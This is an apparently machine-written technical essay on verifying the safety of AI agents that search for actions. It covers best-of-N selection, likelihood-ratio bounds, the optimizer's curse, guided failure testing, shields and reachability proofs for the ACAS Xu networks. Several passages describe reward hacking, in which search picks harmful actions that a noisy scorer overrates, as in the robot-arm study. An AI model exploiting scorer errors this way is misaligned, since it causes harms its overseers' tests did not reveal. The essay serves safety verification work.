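# Verifying safety over every action an agent's search could select

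## What a safety guarantee covers when an agent chooses its actions

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and observes the result. Many current agents are language models that act by calling tools, such as a file reader or a payment service. A safety guarantee for an agent is a claim, backed by evidence, that certain harmful outcomes will not occur or will occur no more often than a stated rate. The evidence usually comes from testing. Engineers test the system on inputs like those it will meet in use, count the failures, and estimate the failure rate for similar inputs in future.

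Passing random tests is weaker evidence of safety when an agent searches for its actions. Such an agent generates many candidate actions, scores each by how well it seems to serve the task, and takes the highest-scoring one. If one action in a million is harmful but scores well, random testing will almost never find it, while the search may select it. Control theory, program verification and reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) all offer guarantees that do not depend on how often an action comes up. These guarantees differ widely in what they cover, and it is easy to mistake a weaker one for a stronger one.

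### An office agent

An agent that handles paperwork for a small firm might have tools for reading files, sending messages and paying invoices. Its action interface $A$ consists of these tools with every argument the agent could supply to them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of runtime checks on tool-using agents, uses a similar email and payments assistant as an example and also defines an action as a type plus its data. The data matter because each combination of payee and amount is a separate payment action, even though they all use the same tool.

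The state $s$ is everything that affects what can happen next: the files, the mailbox, the bank balance, the list of approved payees and a ledger of what the agent has paid today. A policy $\pi$ is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action from what it has observed. Running the policy produces a trajectory of alternating states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$. The starting input, which is the user's request and the contents of the mailbox that morning, varies from day to day. Let $I$ be the set of possible starting states. An input distribution $D$ gives each possible input a probability.

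A world model describes how actions change the state. Here it is a function $T(s,a)$ that returns the set of states that could follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After a payment, either the balance falls and the ledger grows, or the bank rejects the transfer. After a message to a supplier, the reply could be any text. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases its programme on a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of acceptable effects) and a verifier that certifies the system against the specification relative to the model. The paper recommends that the model include too many possible outcomes rather than too few, where feasible. This matters because no proof covers a supplier's reply that the model leaves out.

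The office agent's specification is that it must never pay anyone who is not on the approved list and never pay out more than 10,000 euros in a day. Both requirements are safety properties, which means that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps of a run. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because at any point the confirmation might still be on its way. Since the state includes the ledger, any violation is visible in the state, and $U$ can stand for the set of unsafe states.

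### Four claims

The rare-failure claim is the one that testing supports. When inputs come from $D$, the agent fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,\text{the run of } \pi \text{ from } x \text{ enters } U\,] \le \varepsilon.$$

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the same kind of quantity for a language model $M$ as $\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))=1]$, where $C$ flags a bad output. This probability depends heavily on the input distribution $D$. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, point out that standard benchmarks sample a read-only lookup as often as an irreversible payment, so a low $\varepsilon$ for the office agent might mostly reflect how well it reads files. They replayed 824 recorded trials of agents handling airline requests, using an algorithm that favoured scenarios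 with high-impact failures. With 50 trials, it recovered 86% of the impact-weighted failures that an all-knowing sampler could have found, compared with 25% for even sampling.

In the fixed-policy claim, probability drops out. No state that the agent can enter under its present policy is unsafe, whichever starting state in $I$ it begins from:

$$\mathrm{Reach}_\pi(I) \cap U = \emptyset.$$

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) set out to verify the safety of a drone collision-avoidance controller made of 45 neural networks. The starting states are those in which another aircraft first comes within the drone's 8,000-foot sensor range, and a state is unsafe if the two are less than 500 feet apart. They contrast their method with falsification, which searches for a trajectory that ends in failure. Falsification can prove that a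 system is unsafe but not that it is safe, however long the search runs.

The argmax claim concerns the action that the search picks. Write $C_n(s)$ for the $n$ candidates the search considers in state $s$, and $\hat Q(s,a)$ for the agent's own estimate of an action's value. Then

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a \in C_n(s)} \hat Q(s,a), \qquad T(s, a^*(s)) \cap U = \emptyset.$$

The any-policy claim is about the interface alone. No action in it can cause harm, whatever rule does the choosing:

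$$\mathrm{Reach}_\pi(I) \cap U = \emptyset \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ over } A.$$

The safety claim has to cover sequences of actions and the states they lead to, because one payment of 2,000 euros is harmless but six break the cap. Checking each payment against a fresh ledger would miss this. An engineer could make the claim true for the office agent by having the payment tool check the payee and the running total, and refuse any payment that fails either check. Moon and Varshney (2026) prove in *Containment Verification* claims of this form about the software between a model and its tools. Their proof treats the model as a procedure with an empty body that may return any action of the declared type at any step, so the result doesn't depend on the model's training, competence or intentions.

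### Which claims imply which

For the same world model, starting states $I$ and unsafe set, the any-policy claim implies the other three. It covers every policy, so it implies the fixed-policy claim. The search rule is also a policy, so the argmax is safe in every state the search can reach. If no run from $I$ ever fails, the failure rate is zero for every distribution over $I$.

The fixed-policy claim implies the rare-failure claim with $\varepsilon = 0$, provided $D$ only produces inputs in $I$. It does not imply the any-policy claim, because an agent that never uses the payment tool satisfies the fixed-policy claim even if the tool would pay anyone. Whether the fixed-policy claim covers the argmax depends on how the search finds its candidates. In best-of-$n$ selection, the simplest kind of search, the agent draws $n$ candidates from a base policy and keeps the top scorer. *Optimizing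 the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that the base policy could have produced every action this method returns. So a fixed-policy claim that covers everything the base policy does with nonzero probability also covers best-of-$n$ selection from that policy. This argument does not extend to a search that goes beyond the base policy's candidates by enumerating the interface or retraining the model.

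For a language model, the fixed-policy claim is about as hard to prove as the any-policy claim unless the sampler cuts off low-probability tokens. Without that cutoff, ordinary sampling gives every token a probability above zero, so the model might emit any action that can be written as a tool call.

An argmax claim about a single state is weak because the chosen action can avoid $U$ now but make entering it unavoidable later. For example, the office agent might sign a contract today whose automatic instalment breaks the payment cap tomorrow, whatever the agent does then. But if the claim holds in every state that the search can reach, it amounts to the fixed-policy claim for the searching agent. This follows by induction, since the run starts outside $U$ and each step keeps it outside.

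The rare-failure claim implies none of the three stronger claims. Suppose one input in 100,000 contains an invoice with a forged notice that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent believes it and pays the forger. The rare-failure claim holds with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. But the input belongs to $I$, so an unsafe state is reachable under the present policy. The bad payment is the highest-scoring action in that state and the interface allows it, so all three stronger claims are false.

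A smaller $\varepsilon$ does not help, since the same scenario is possible at any value above zero. A value of exactly zero would give the fixed-policy claim if there were countably many starting states and $D$ gave each one a positive probability, but no finite test can establish that value. As Wu and Hilton note, when the true probability is far below $1/n$, a sample of $n$ inputs almost always contains no failures, so it cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Their estimators improve on sampling for single-token outputs of small models, but they leave models that form and execute plans to future work.

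The distribution $D$ also changes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million test miles without trouble, after which human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Other people change the distribution in that example, but a searching agent also changes it because its choices determine which states come next.

A safety guarantee depends on whether an error is small everywhere or only on average. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares two evaluations of a policy, the specified one, $G_S$, and the intended one, $G_H$. If they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy in a finite set, the policy that maximizes $G_S$ falls short of the best available $G_H$ by at most $2\varepsilon$, because $G_S$ may overrate that policy by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the true best by $\varepsilon$. If they differ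 by $\varepsilon$ only on average over tested cases, no such bound follows, because maximization can select a policy where the error is large. Even the uniform bound covers only what $G_H$ measures, so if $G_H$ leaves out the payment cap, a near-optimal policy may still break the cap.

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees on a similar scale, from empirical (the inputs someone tried) through distributional (a stipulated input distribution) to universal (every value of the action type). The rare-failure claim is distributional and the any-policy claim is universal. Their scale has no separate level for claims about one policy or one argmax. This is a weakness, because these are the claims that go out of date.

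### How a claim about the argmax goes stale

The function $a^*(s)$ is defined by a scoring function and a candidate set. If a developer retrains the scorer or gives the search more time, $a^*$ becomes a different function, and the old evidence concerns actions the agent may no longer pick. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes this dependence explicit by treating best-of-$n$ as a family of policies, one for each $n$ up to a maximum budget $N$. Raising $N$ adds unexamined policies to the family.

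Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured the effect on simulated robot arms. The base policy proposes $N$ short movements, a simulator predicts where each would lead, and the robot executes the best-scoring one. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the predicting simulator only. In one analysis, they discarded every candidate that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the one with the highest task score from the rest. On the same saved states, the number of decisions that were in fact unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that rise could come from states where none of the first five candidates looked safe, since the rule then picked nothing and the count left those states out. On one task, placing a banana, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 40% at $N=5$ to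 80% at $N=50$, so a safety test with 5 candidates would have badly underestimated the risk with 50.

The team picked that task because it showed the effect strongly, and ran ten episodes per setting. Pooled over all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, the share of episodes with violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 75. With an accurate simulator, it would have fallen to 4.5%. More search therefore does not always mean more danger, but a result at one budget is poor evidence about another, in either direction.

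The any-policy claim does not depend on $\hat Q$ or $n$, so it still holds if the firm swaps in a stronger model, retrains the scorer or multiplies the search budget by a thousand. It may no longer hold if the interface or the world changes. Moon and Varshney warn that if the firm adds a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands, the guarantee is reduced to whatever holds for the shell. But an engineer chooses to add a tool and can review that choice, whereas the argmax can change with every training run.

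### From situation to method

Most useful interfaces are not safe under every policy an agent could follow, and much of the work in this field narrows an interface until it is. A shield does this state by state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a map from each state to a set of allowed actions, which overrides the agent only when its choice falls outside the set. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every state-action pair from a model and masks the unsafe actions at each step. Under the shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), any policy that chooses actions based only on the current state is provably safe. These constructions need a model of the dynamics. Where the model is uncertain, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*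 (2026) requires that the agent still have a compliant way to continue even if an adversary picks among the admissible transitions.

Some harms cannot be defined by a checkable condition. Ray distinguishes a cap on payments, which a counter can enforce, from a ban on emailing personal information to outsiders, which needs a fallible judge to decide what counts as personal information. Relying on a judge makes the guarantee statistical again. If even a statistical guarantee is not possible, a developer can limit how far the optimized agent departs from a policy with a good record. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such limits. In its model, a sufficiently capable maximizer of an imperfect reward causes catastrophe, while a suitably constrained one can still do better than the status quo.

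*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirement and able to preserve the agent's usefulness. The choice of method depends on what the developer knows.

| Situation | Method | Claim it can support | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics, fixed controller | Reachability analysis | Fixed-policy | The controller does not change after the proof |
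| Known dynamics, any policy | Shield | Any-policy, over the allowed actions | The model includes every transition that can occur |
| Software boundary | Proof about the tool interface | Any-policy | Every effect passes through the interface |
| Harm that only a judge can recognize | Calibrated learned gate | Rare-failure | Harmful proposals in use resemble those in the calibration set |
| A trusted policy to stay near | Limit on the likelihood ratio | Rare-failure, with a larger $\varepsilon$ | The trusted policy's own failure rate is known and low |
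| Uncertain world model | Robust shield or pessimistic planning | Any-policy or argmax, under every model still in play | The true world is among those models |

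## How search raises a low average failure rate

Ordinary testing usually takes less work than the methods in that table, so a developer should first find out whether it is enough. The developer can do this by multiplying an upper limit on how often the agent fails without search by the largest factor by which search can raise the probability of any action. If the product is a tolerable failure rate, ordinary testing is enough.

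### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the office agent's developers run it 3,000 times on inputs drawn from $D$. In each episode the agent draws one action from its base policy and carries it out, and none of the episodes fails. If the episodes are independent and the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.001. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

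After $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for $n$ above 30. Many surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations without a death.

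The true rate may be far lower, but a guarantee built on these tests has to allow for 0.1%.

### Picking the best of N

Now let the agent use best-of-$N$ selection, with $N$ independent draws from the same base policy. The worst case for safety is that every harmful action outscores every harmless one. A single harmful candidate is then enough to cause a failure, and the chance of that is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

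| Candidates drawn, $N$ | Chance of a harmful choice if $p$ = 0.1% | Clean single-draw tests needed to keep it below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3,000,000 |

The agent proposes harmful actions exactly as often in the last row as in the first. The whole increase comes from selection.

Harmful actions need not score highest, though, and the effect of search depends heavily on where they rank. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each choice when no two actions have the same score. Let $F(a)$ be the share of base-policy draws that score no higher than action $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the share that score strictly lower. The best of $N$ draws scores no higher than $a$ only if all $N$ of them do, which has probability $F(a)^N$. Subtracting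 the cases in which all $N$ score strictly lower leaves

$$\pi_N(a) = F(a)^N - F^-(a)^N.$$

The same subtraction works for a band of scores. Suppose the harmful actions make up the 0.1% of draws that rank just below the top 1%. Best-of-100 then picks one of them 3.5% of the time, 35 times the base rate. Best-of-1,000 picks one only about 0.003% of the time, because its draws almost always include a harmless candidate from the top 1%. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at 0.1% whatever $N$ is. The developers can't tell from the 3,000 clean tests which of these cases applies, because the tests produced no harmful action whose score they could check.

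One sound approach is to test the agent with its search switched on. If a best-of-100 agent completes 3,000 episodes without a failure, that bounds its failure rate at 0.1%. The test takes 300,000 draws, the same number as in the table, but the agent only has to carry out 3,000 actions. The bound no longer applies if the scorer or $N$ changes. In the example of the band below the top 1%, a developer who tested at $N=1{,}000$ and later cut $N$ to 100 would raise the failure rate more than a thousandfold.

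### The likelihood-ratio bound

A more general bound makes no assumption about the scorer. Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, $\pi$ the policy that results from the search, and $B$ the set of harmful actions in some state. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_0(a)$ gives

$$\pi(B) = \sum_{a \in B} \pi_0(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} \;\le\; M \sum_{a \in B} \pi_0(a) = M\,\pi_0(B), \qquad M = \max_a \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

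The failure rate under the new policy is at most the largest likelihood ratio times the failure rate under the base policy. If the ratio is at most $M$ in every state the tests sampled from, the bound also holds on average over $D$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) calls this maximum uniform coverage, since it measures how well the base policy covers another policy's actions.

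For best-of-$N$, $M$ is at most $N$, because the search can return $a$ only if at least one of the $N$ draws was $a$, and the chance of that is at most $N\pi_0(a)$. This is true even if an attacker wrote the scorer. The bound can be loose. In an example that Beirami and colleagues use for another purpose, the base policy has two equally likely outputs, so no search can make either more than twice as likely, however many candidates it draws.

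The bound weakens quickly when an agent searches at every step of a long task. Over a whole run, the likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios at each step (the environment's probabilities cancel). An agent that picks the best of 10 actions at each of 20 steps could make some runs $10^{20}$ times more likely. An agent that draws 10 complete plans from its base policy and carries out the best one has a ratio of at most 10. Tests of the base policy provide almost no evidence about the first agent's safety, though it isn't necessarily more dangerous than the second.

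An argmax over the whole interface is worse still, because it gives its chosen action $a^*$ a probability of one, which makes the ratio $1/\pi_0(a^*)$. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) count about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs for GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At least one of those outputs must have a base probability of $10^{-47}$ or less. If the argmax picks that output, the bound on the failure rate is at least $10^{47}$ times 0.1%, which is far above 100% and so rules nothing out. An action that the base policy never takes has an infinite ratio. Quantilizers and conformal policy control are both designed to keep the ratio small, but they lose some performance as a result.

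### The optimizer's curse

A search for the highest-scoring action favors actions whose scores are too high by mistake, as well as actions that are really valuable. It can therefore select a harmful action that was scored too highly, even if the developer trained the scorer to mark such actions down. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when a decision maker ranks options by noisy estimates and picks the top one, the estimate for that option is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

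Their simplest case has three options with equal true values, and the estimates have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The excess is about 2.0 with 30 options, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000. It grows slowly but without limit, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ options.

Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though by less than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original figures, which came from a mistake in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At two standard deviations, the decision maker picks the right option 92% of the time but still overestimates its value by 0.21.

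*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post that shares the paper's title, uses decision trees to argue that a good choice can come with an inflated estimate of its value. Someone who takes the better-looking of two options at every branch may be deciding as well as the data allow, and will still overestimate the value of the whole tree. If the options have equal true values and equally noisy estimates, the only loss is a less accurate forecast.

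An agent makes worse choices when some scores are noisier than others, which is usually the case. Suppose 900 of the office agent's 1,000 candidates are familiar actions, whose scores have an error of 0.2, and 100 are unusual ones with an error of 1. If all the actions are worth the same, the highest-scoring familiar action scores about 0.6 above its true value and the highest-scoring unusual one about 2.5 above. The agent almost always picks an unusual action, and would still do so more than 99% of the time if every unusual action were worth one unit less. If the scorer is noisy about unusual actions because they were rare in its training data, they are also the actions that tests of the base policy covered least. The curse partly explains Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

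Huang and colleagues put a rate on the damage for best-of-$N$. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error over the base policy's own outputs, which is what a held-out test set measures. The expected error on the selected output can be as large as

$$\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}.$$

This follows from the likelihood-ratio limit of $N$ and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A scorer that is typically off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could be off by 0.5 on the answers that best-of-100 returns. Huang and colleagues also prove that on some problems the loss grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiment on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell, while the scorer's rating of the chosen answers stayed high.

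*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that good test accuracy, the usual defence of a scorer, offers little protection against overstated gains. The researchers found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model to data, used it to choose better decisions and reported the improvement. All but two measured the improvement with a fitted model, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions. To see how misleading this could be, the researchers simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no rule could beat random assignment. The standard method reported employment gains of around 60%, which is within the range of published estimates for real refugee matching (22% to 75%).

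That simulation doesn't show that the real gains are zero. One of the matching teams has since started making estimates that don't use the model, and Bastani and colleagues call its preliminary results promising. The simulation matters for a searching agent because the common safeguards failed, even in combination. A model can be accurate, stable and well calibrated on past decisions and still be wrong about the decisions an optimizer selects. Splitting the data, using one model to choose decisions and a separately trained one to evaluate them, doesn't help if both have the same bias. A developer who adds a second scorer to check the first should expect the same problem if both were trained on similar data.

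### An error bound for every action at once

If the estimate for every action the search could return is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then so is the estimate for the action it selects, which limits the error from the curse to $\varepsilon$. But such a uniform bound is hard to obtain.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the price when the estimates come from testing. Run one plan $m$ times independently and record the share of runs that fail. The chance that this share is more than $\varepsilon$ from the plan's true failure probability is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. For $K$ plans, the chance that any of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $K$ times as large, which is called a union bound. Setting the total to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

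$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An agent with 10 actions at each of 20 steps has $K = 10^{20}$ possible plans. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 249,000 tests of every plan, only 13 or 14 times the 18,400 or so needed to test a single plan on its own. But because there are so many plans, the total is $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ tests, which would take about 800 billion years at a million tests a second.

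Checking only for plans that never fail takes fewer runs but doesn't change the conclusion, because every plan must still be run. The rule of three extends to $K$ plans by replacing the 3 with $\ln(20K)$. For $10^{20}$ plans this is 49, so 4,900 runs of every plan without a failure would bound each plan's failure rate at 1%.

Testing becomes practical if each test counts for many plans. Suppose the chance of failing at a step depends only on the current state and action, and there are 1,000 states. With 10 actions, there are 10,000 pairs of state and action, and all $10^{20}$ plans are built from these pairs. About 24,400 tests of each pair without a failure would limit its failure probability to 0.05%. Over 20 steps, no plan could then fail more than 1% of the time, and neither could any policy that reacts to what it observes. This takes 244 million tests in total, which is feasible in a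 fast simulator.

This saving depends on the state containing everything that affects the risk, and on testers being able to set up each state and try each action in it. A language model's state includes the text it has read so far, so the same state almost never occurs twice, and the developer can't rely on a table of state-action pairs. The developer instead needs a model that predicts the risk in untested cases, and a reason to trust its predictions everywhere the search might go. Held-out accuracy doesn't supply that reason, as the refugee simulation showed. Sometimes the structure is simple enough to reason about directly. If a payment tool refuses any total above 10,000 euros, the developer can tell that the limit applies to every plan without sampling any.

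### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers can use selection too. In an early demonstration, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind team trained two kinds of agent in simulation. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The finished humanoid agents left almost no failures to learn from, since the median across five agents was one fall in 110,000 episodes.

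The researchers solved this problem with data from the agents' training, since half-trained agents fall much more often than finished ones. They recorded the starting pose and outcome of each training episode and trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They then tested a finished agent using best-of-$N$, with predicted failure as the score. They drew many starting conditions from the usual distribution, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

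| | Random testing, median episodes to first failure | Guided testing, median episodes to first failure | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

To have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, a random tester would need about 330,000 episodes (3 times 110,000, by the rule of three), more than all of training had used. In another trial, the team compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and 36 of them never failed in random tests that ran to 500,000 episodes. A developer would have had no basis for choosing among those 36 from these tests. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable.

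In the humanoid result, choosing among starting poses raised the failure rate about 3,000-fold, even though the poses all came from the usual distribution and the agent was unchanged. By the likelihood-ratio bound, the tester must have chosen from at least about 3,000 poses each time. If an agent's own score tracked danger as closely as the tester's selection did, its search would have the same effect on its actions.

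Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are, so Uesato and colleagues estimated the rate with importance sampling. They sampled risky starting conditions more often than they naturally occur and gave each one a correspondingly smaller weight in the average. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 humanoid episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For driving, they needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000. The method assumes that finished agents fail in ways related to how half-trained ones did. If the predictor misses some kind of failure, the estimate will often be too low.

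*DreamTest* (2026), which also guides its search with a learned failure predictor, identifies two flaws in how researchers had evaluated these methods. Labels recorded during training can be out of date, because the finished agent may handle a situation that an earlier version could not, and searches that start from known failures may only find those failures again. *DreamTest* reran each case with the final agent and counted only new failures. By that count, the best versions of its method still found more failures on average than the alternatives on all three benchmarks. When testers have no idea where the failures lie, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading the tests evenly over the input space.

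In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to make a language model produce a given bad output, even when its usual answer was harmless. They fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries and extrapolated to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they can account for more users, but not for an agent or an attacker that starts to choose queries by their effect.

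Yang and colleagues come closest to a successor of the DeepMind work for language models, with the difference that they hold the input fixed and study rare outcomes of the model's own random choices. They adjust the weights of a copy of the model until it produces a specified bad output much more often, while a penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original. Then they sample outputs $y_i$ from the copy $q$ and estimate the failure rate of the original model $\pi_0$ as

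$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ is bad}]\;\frac{\pi_0(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

A failing output that the copy produces a million times as often as the original counts as a millionth of a failure. The tests covered more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the easiest family of events to verify, at probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than $10^{-7}$ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

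Numbers like these could make the likelihood-ratio bound practical. To keep the failure rate of best-of-1,000 below 0.1%, the base rate has to be below one in a million, which would take 3 million tests without a failure to show by plain sampling. If an estimate of $10^{-8}$ were 16 times too low, the true rate would still be well below one in a million. But the rule of three gives a 95% limit that holds however failures arise, as long as the tests are independent draws from the right distribution, while the importance-sampling estimate depends on how well the altered copy covers the ways to fail. If the copy rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model produces, a run of 128 samples will probably contain none of it, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of the error in the sample.

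## Computing every state a fixed controller can reach

Even well-guided sampling can miss a whole kind of failure. Reachability analysis rules this out for systems that follow known equations. An engineer computes a set that contains every state the system could enter, then checks that the set contains no unsafe states. A successful check proves the fixed-policy claim. A controller is a policy that steers a machine, and the controllers in this section are small neural networks with fixed weights.

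### Working forward and backward

Forward analysis begins with the states in which a run can start.

1. Let $R_0$ be the set of starting states $I$.
2. Find a set $A_k$ that contains every action the controller could choose in any state of $R_k$.
3. Using the world model, find a set $R_{k+1}$ that contains every state those actions could lead to from $R_k$.
4. Check whether $R_{k+1}$ overlaps the unsafe set $U$. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new set.

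A proof that computes 50 steps covers only those 50 steps. If the set of reachable states stops changing from one step to the next, further steps would only reproduce it, so the proof covers all later steps. A machine also keeps moving between its controller's decisions, so a complete proof has to cover those moments too. Clavière and colleagues criticize an earlier analysis of an aircraft controller for checking only at separate instants.

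Backward analysis begins with the unsafe states. The engineer finds every state from which the controller would enter $U$ in one step, then the predecessors of those states, and so on. If the chain dies out without including a starting state, the system is safe. This works well when the unsafe states take up much less room than the starting states. A chain that does lead back to a starting state also gives the engineer a specific run to replay. (A related calculation, which looks for states that no choice of action could rescue, yields the safe set that shields use.)

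The exact sets are often too complicated to store, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one. If the larger set avoids $U$, so does the true set. If it overlaps $U$, the system may be unsafe, or the overlap may be a false alarm caused by the extra states.

### A false alarm in two steps

Suppose a system's state is a single number $x$ that starts anywhere in $[0,1]$. The controller sets $u = -x$, and the next state is $x + 0.5u$. Each step therefore halves $x$, and the exact set of states reachable after two steps is $[0, 0.25]$.

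Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute such sets, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. In the first step $u$ lies in $[-1, 0]$, so $0.5u$ lies in $[-0.5, 0]$, and adding this to $[0,1]$ gives $[-0.5, 1]$. In the second step $u$ lies in $[-1, 0.5]$, and the same addition gives $[-1, 1.25]$. If the state must stay below 1.1, the check fails, although the true state never exceeds 1.

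The value 1.25 comes from adding $x = 1$ to half of $u = 0.5$. The controller never outputs 0.5 at $x = 1$, but interval arithmetic ignores the dependence of $u$ on $x$. The error compounds because the interval grows 50% wider at every step. After ten steps it is about 58 wide, while the true set is about 0.001 wide.

One remedy is to track the dependence. If we write the starting set as $x = 0.5 + 0.5\alpha$, with $\alpha$ anywhere in $[-1,1]$, then $u = -0.5 - 0.5\alpha$, and the next state is $0.25 + 0.25\alpha$, which covers exactly $[0, 0.5]$. A second step gives exactly $[0, 0.25]$. A zonotope extends this idea to many dimensions, with several shared variables like $\alpha$. Zonotopes are exact for linear systems, but a neural network is nonlinear, and each nonlinear operation adds an error term that the tool must either carry through every later step or merge into a looser bound. *Polynomial*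 zonotopes also allow products of the shared variables, so they can follow curved, non-convex sets more closely. CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses them for both networks and complete control systems, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

The other remedy is to split the starting set and treat each piece separately.

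| | Exact set | Interval arithmetic | Interval arithmetic on two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] |
| After one step | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.25, 0.5] and [0, 0.75] |
| After two steps | [0, 0.25] | [−1, 1.25] | [−0.5, 0.625] and [−0.375, 0.75] |

Cutting the set once removes the false alarm but requires doing the calculation twice. The number of calculations rises quickly with the number of dimensions, since halving every dimension of a 12-dimensional set produces 4,096 pieces.

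### What researchers proved about the ACAS Xu networks

Clavière and colleagues analysed ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the drone is clear of conflict. The original design reads this advice from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine options). It scores the five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the best score. The controller is thus an argmax over five actions, and a proof about the whole system covers whichever action the argmax picks, as long as the weights stay the same.

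*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove facts about these networks. Each contains 300 ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A solver that tried both cases for every unit might have to examine $2^{300}$ combinations. The new solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear constraints. It lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits the unit into two cases only after five repairs. Once it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds it had derived often determined which case applied to each of the others.

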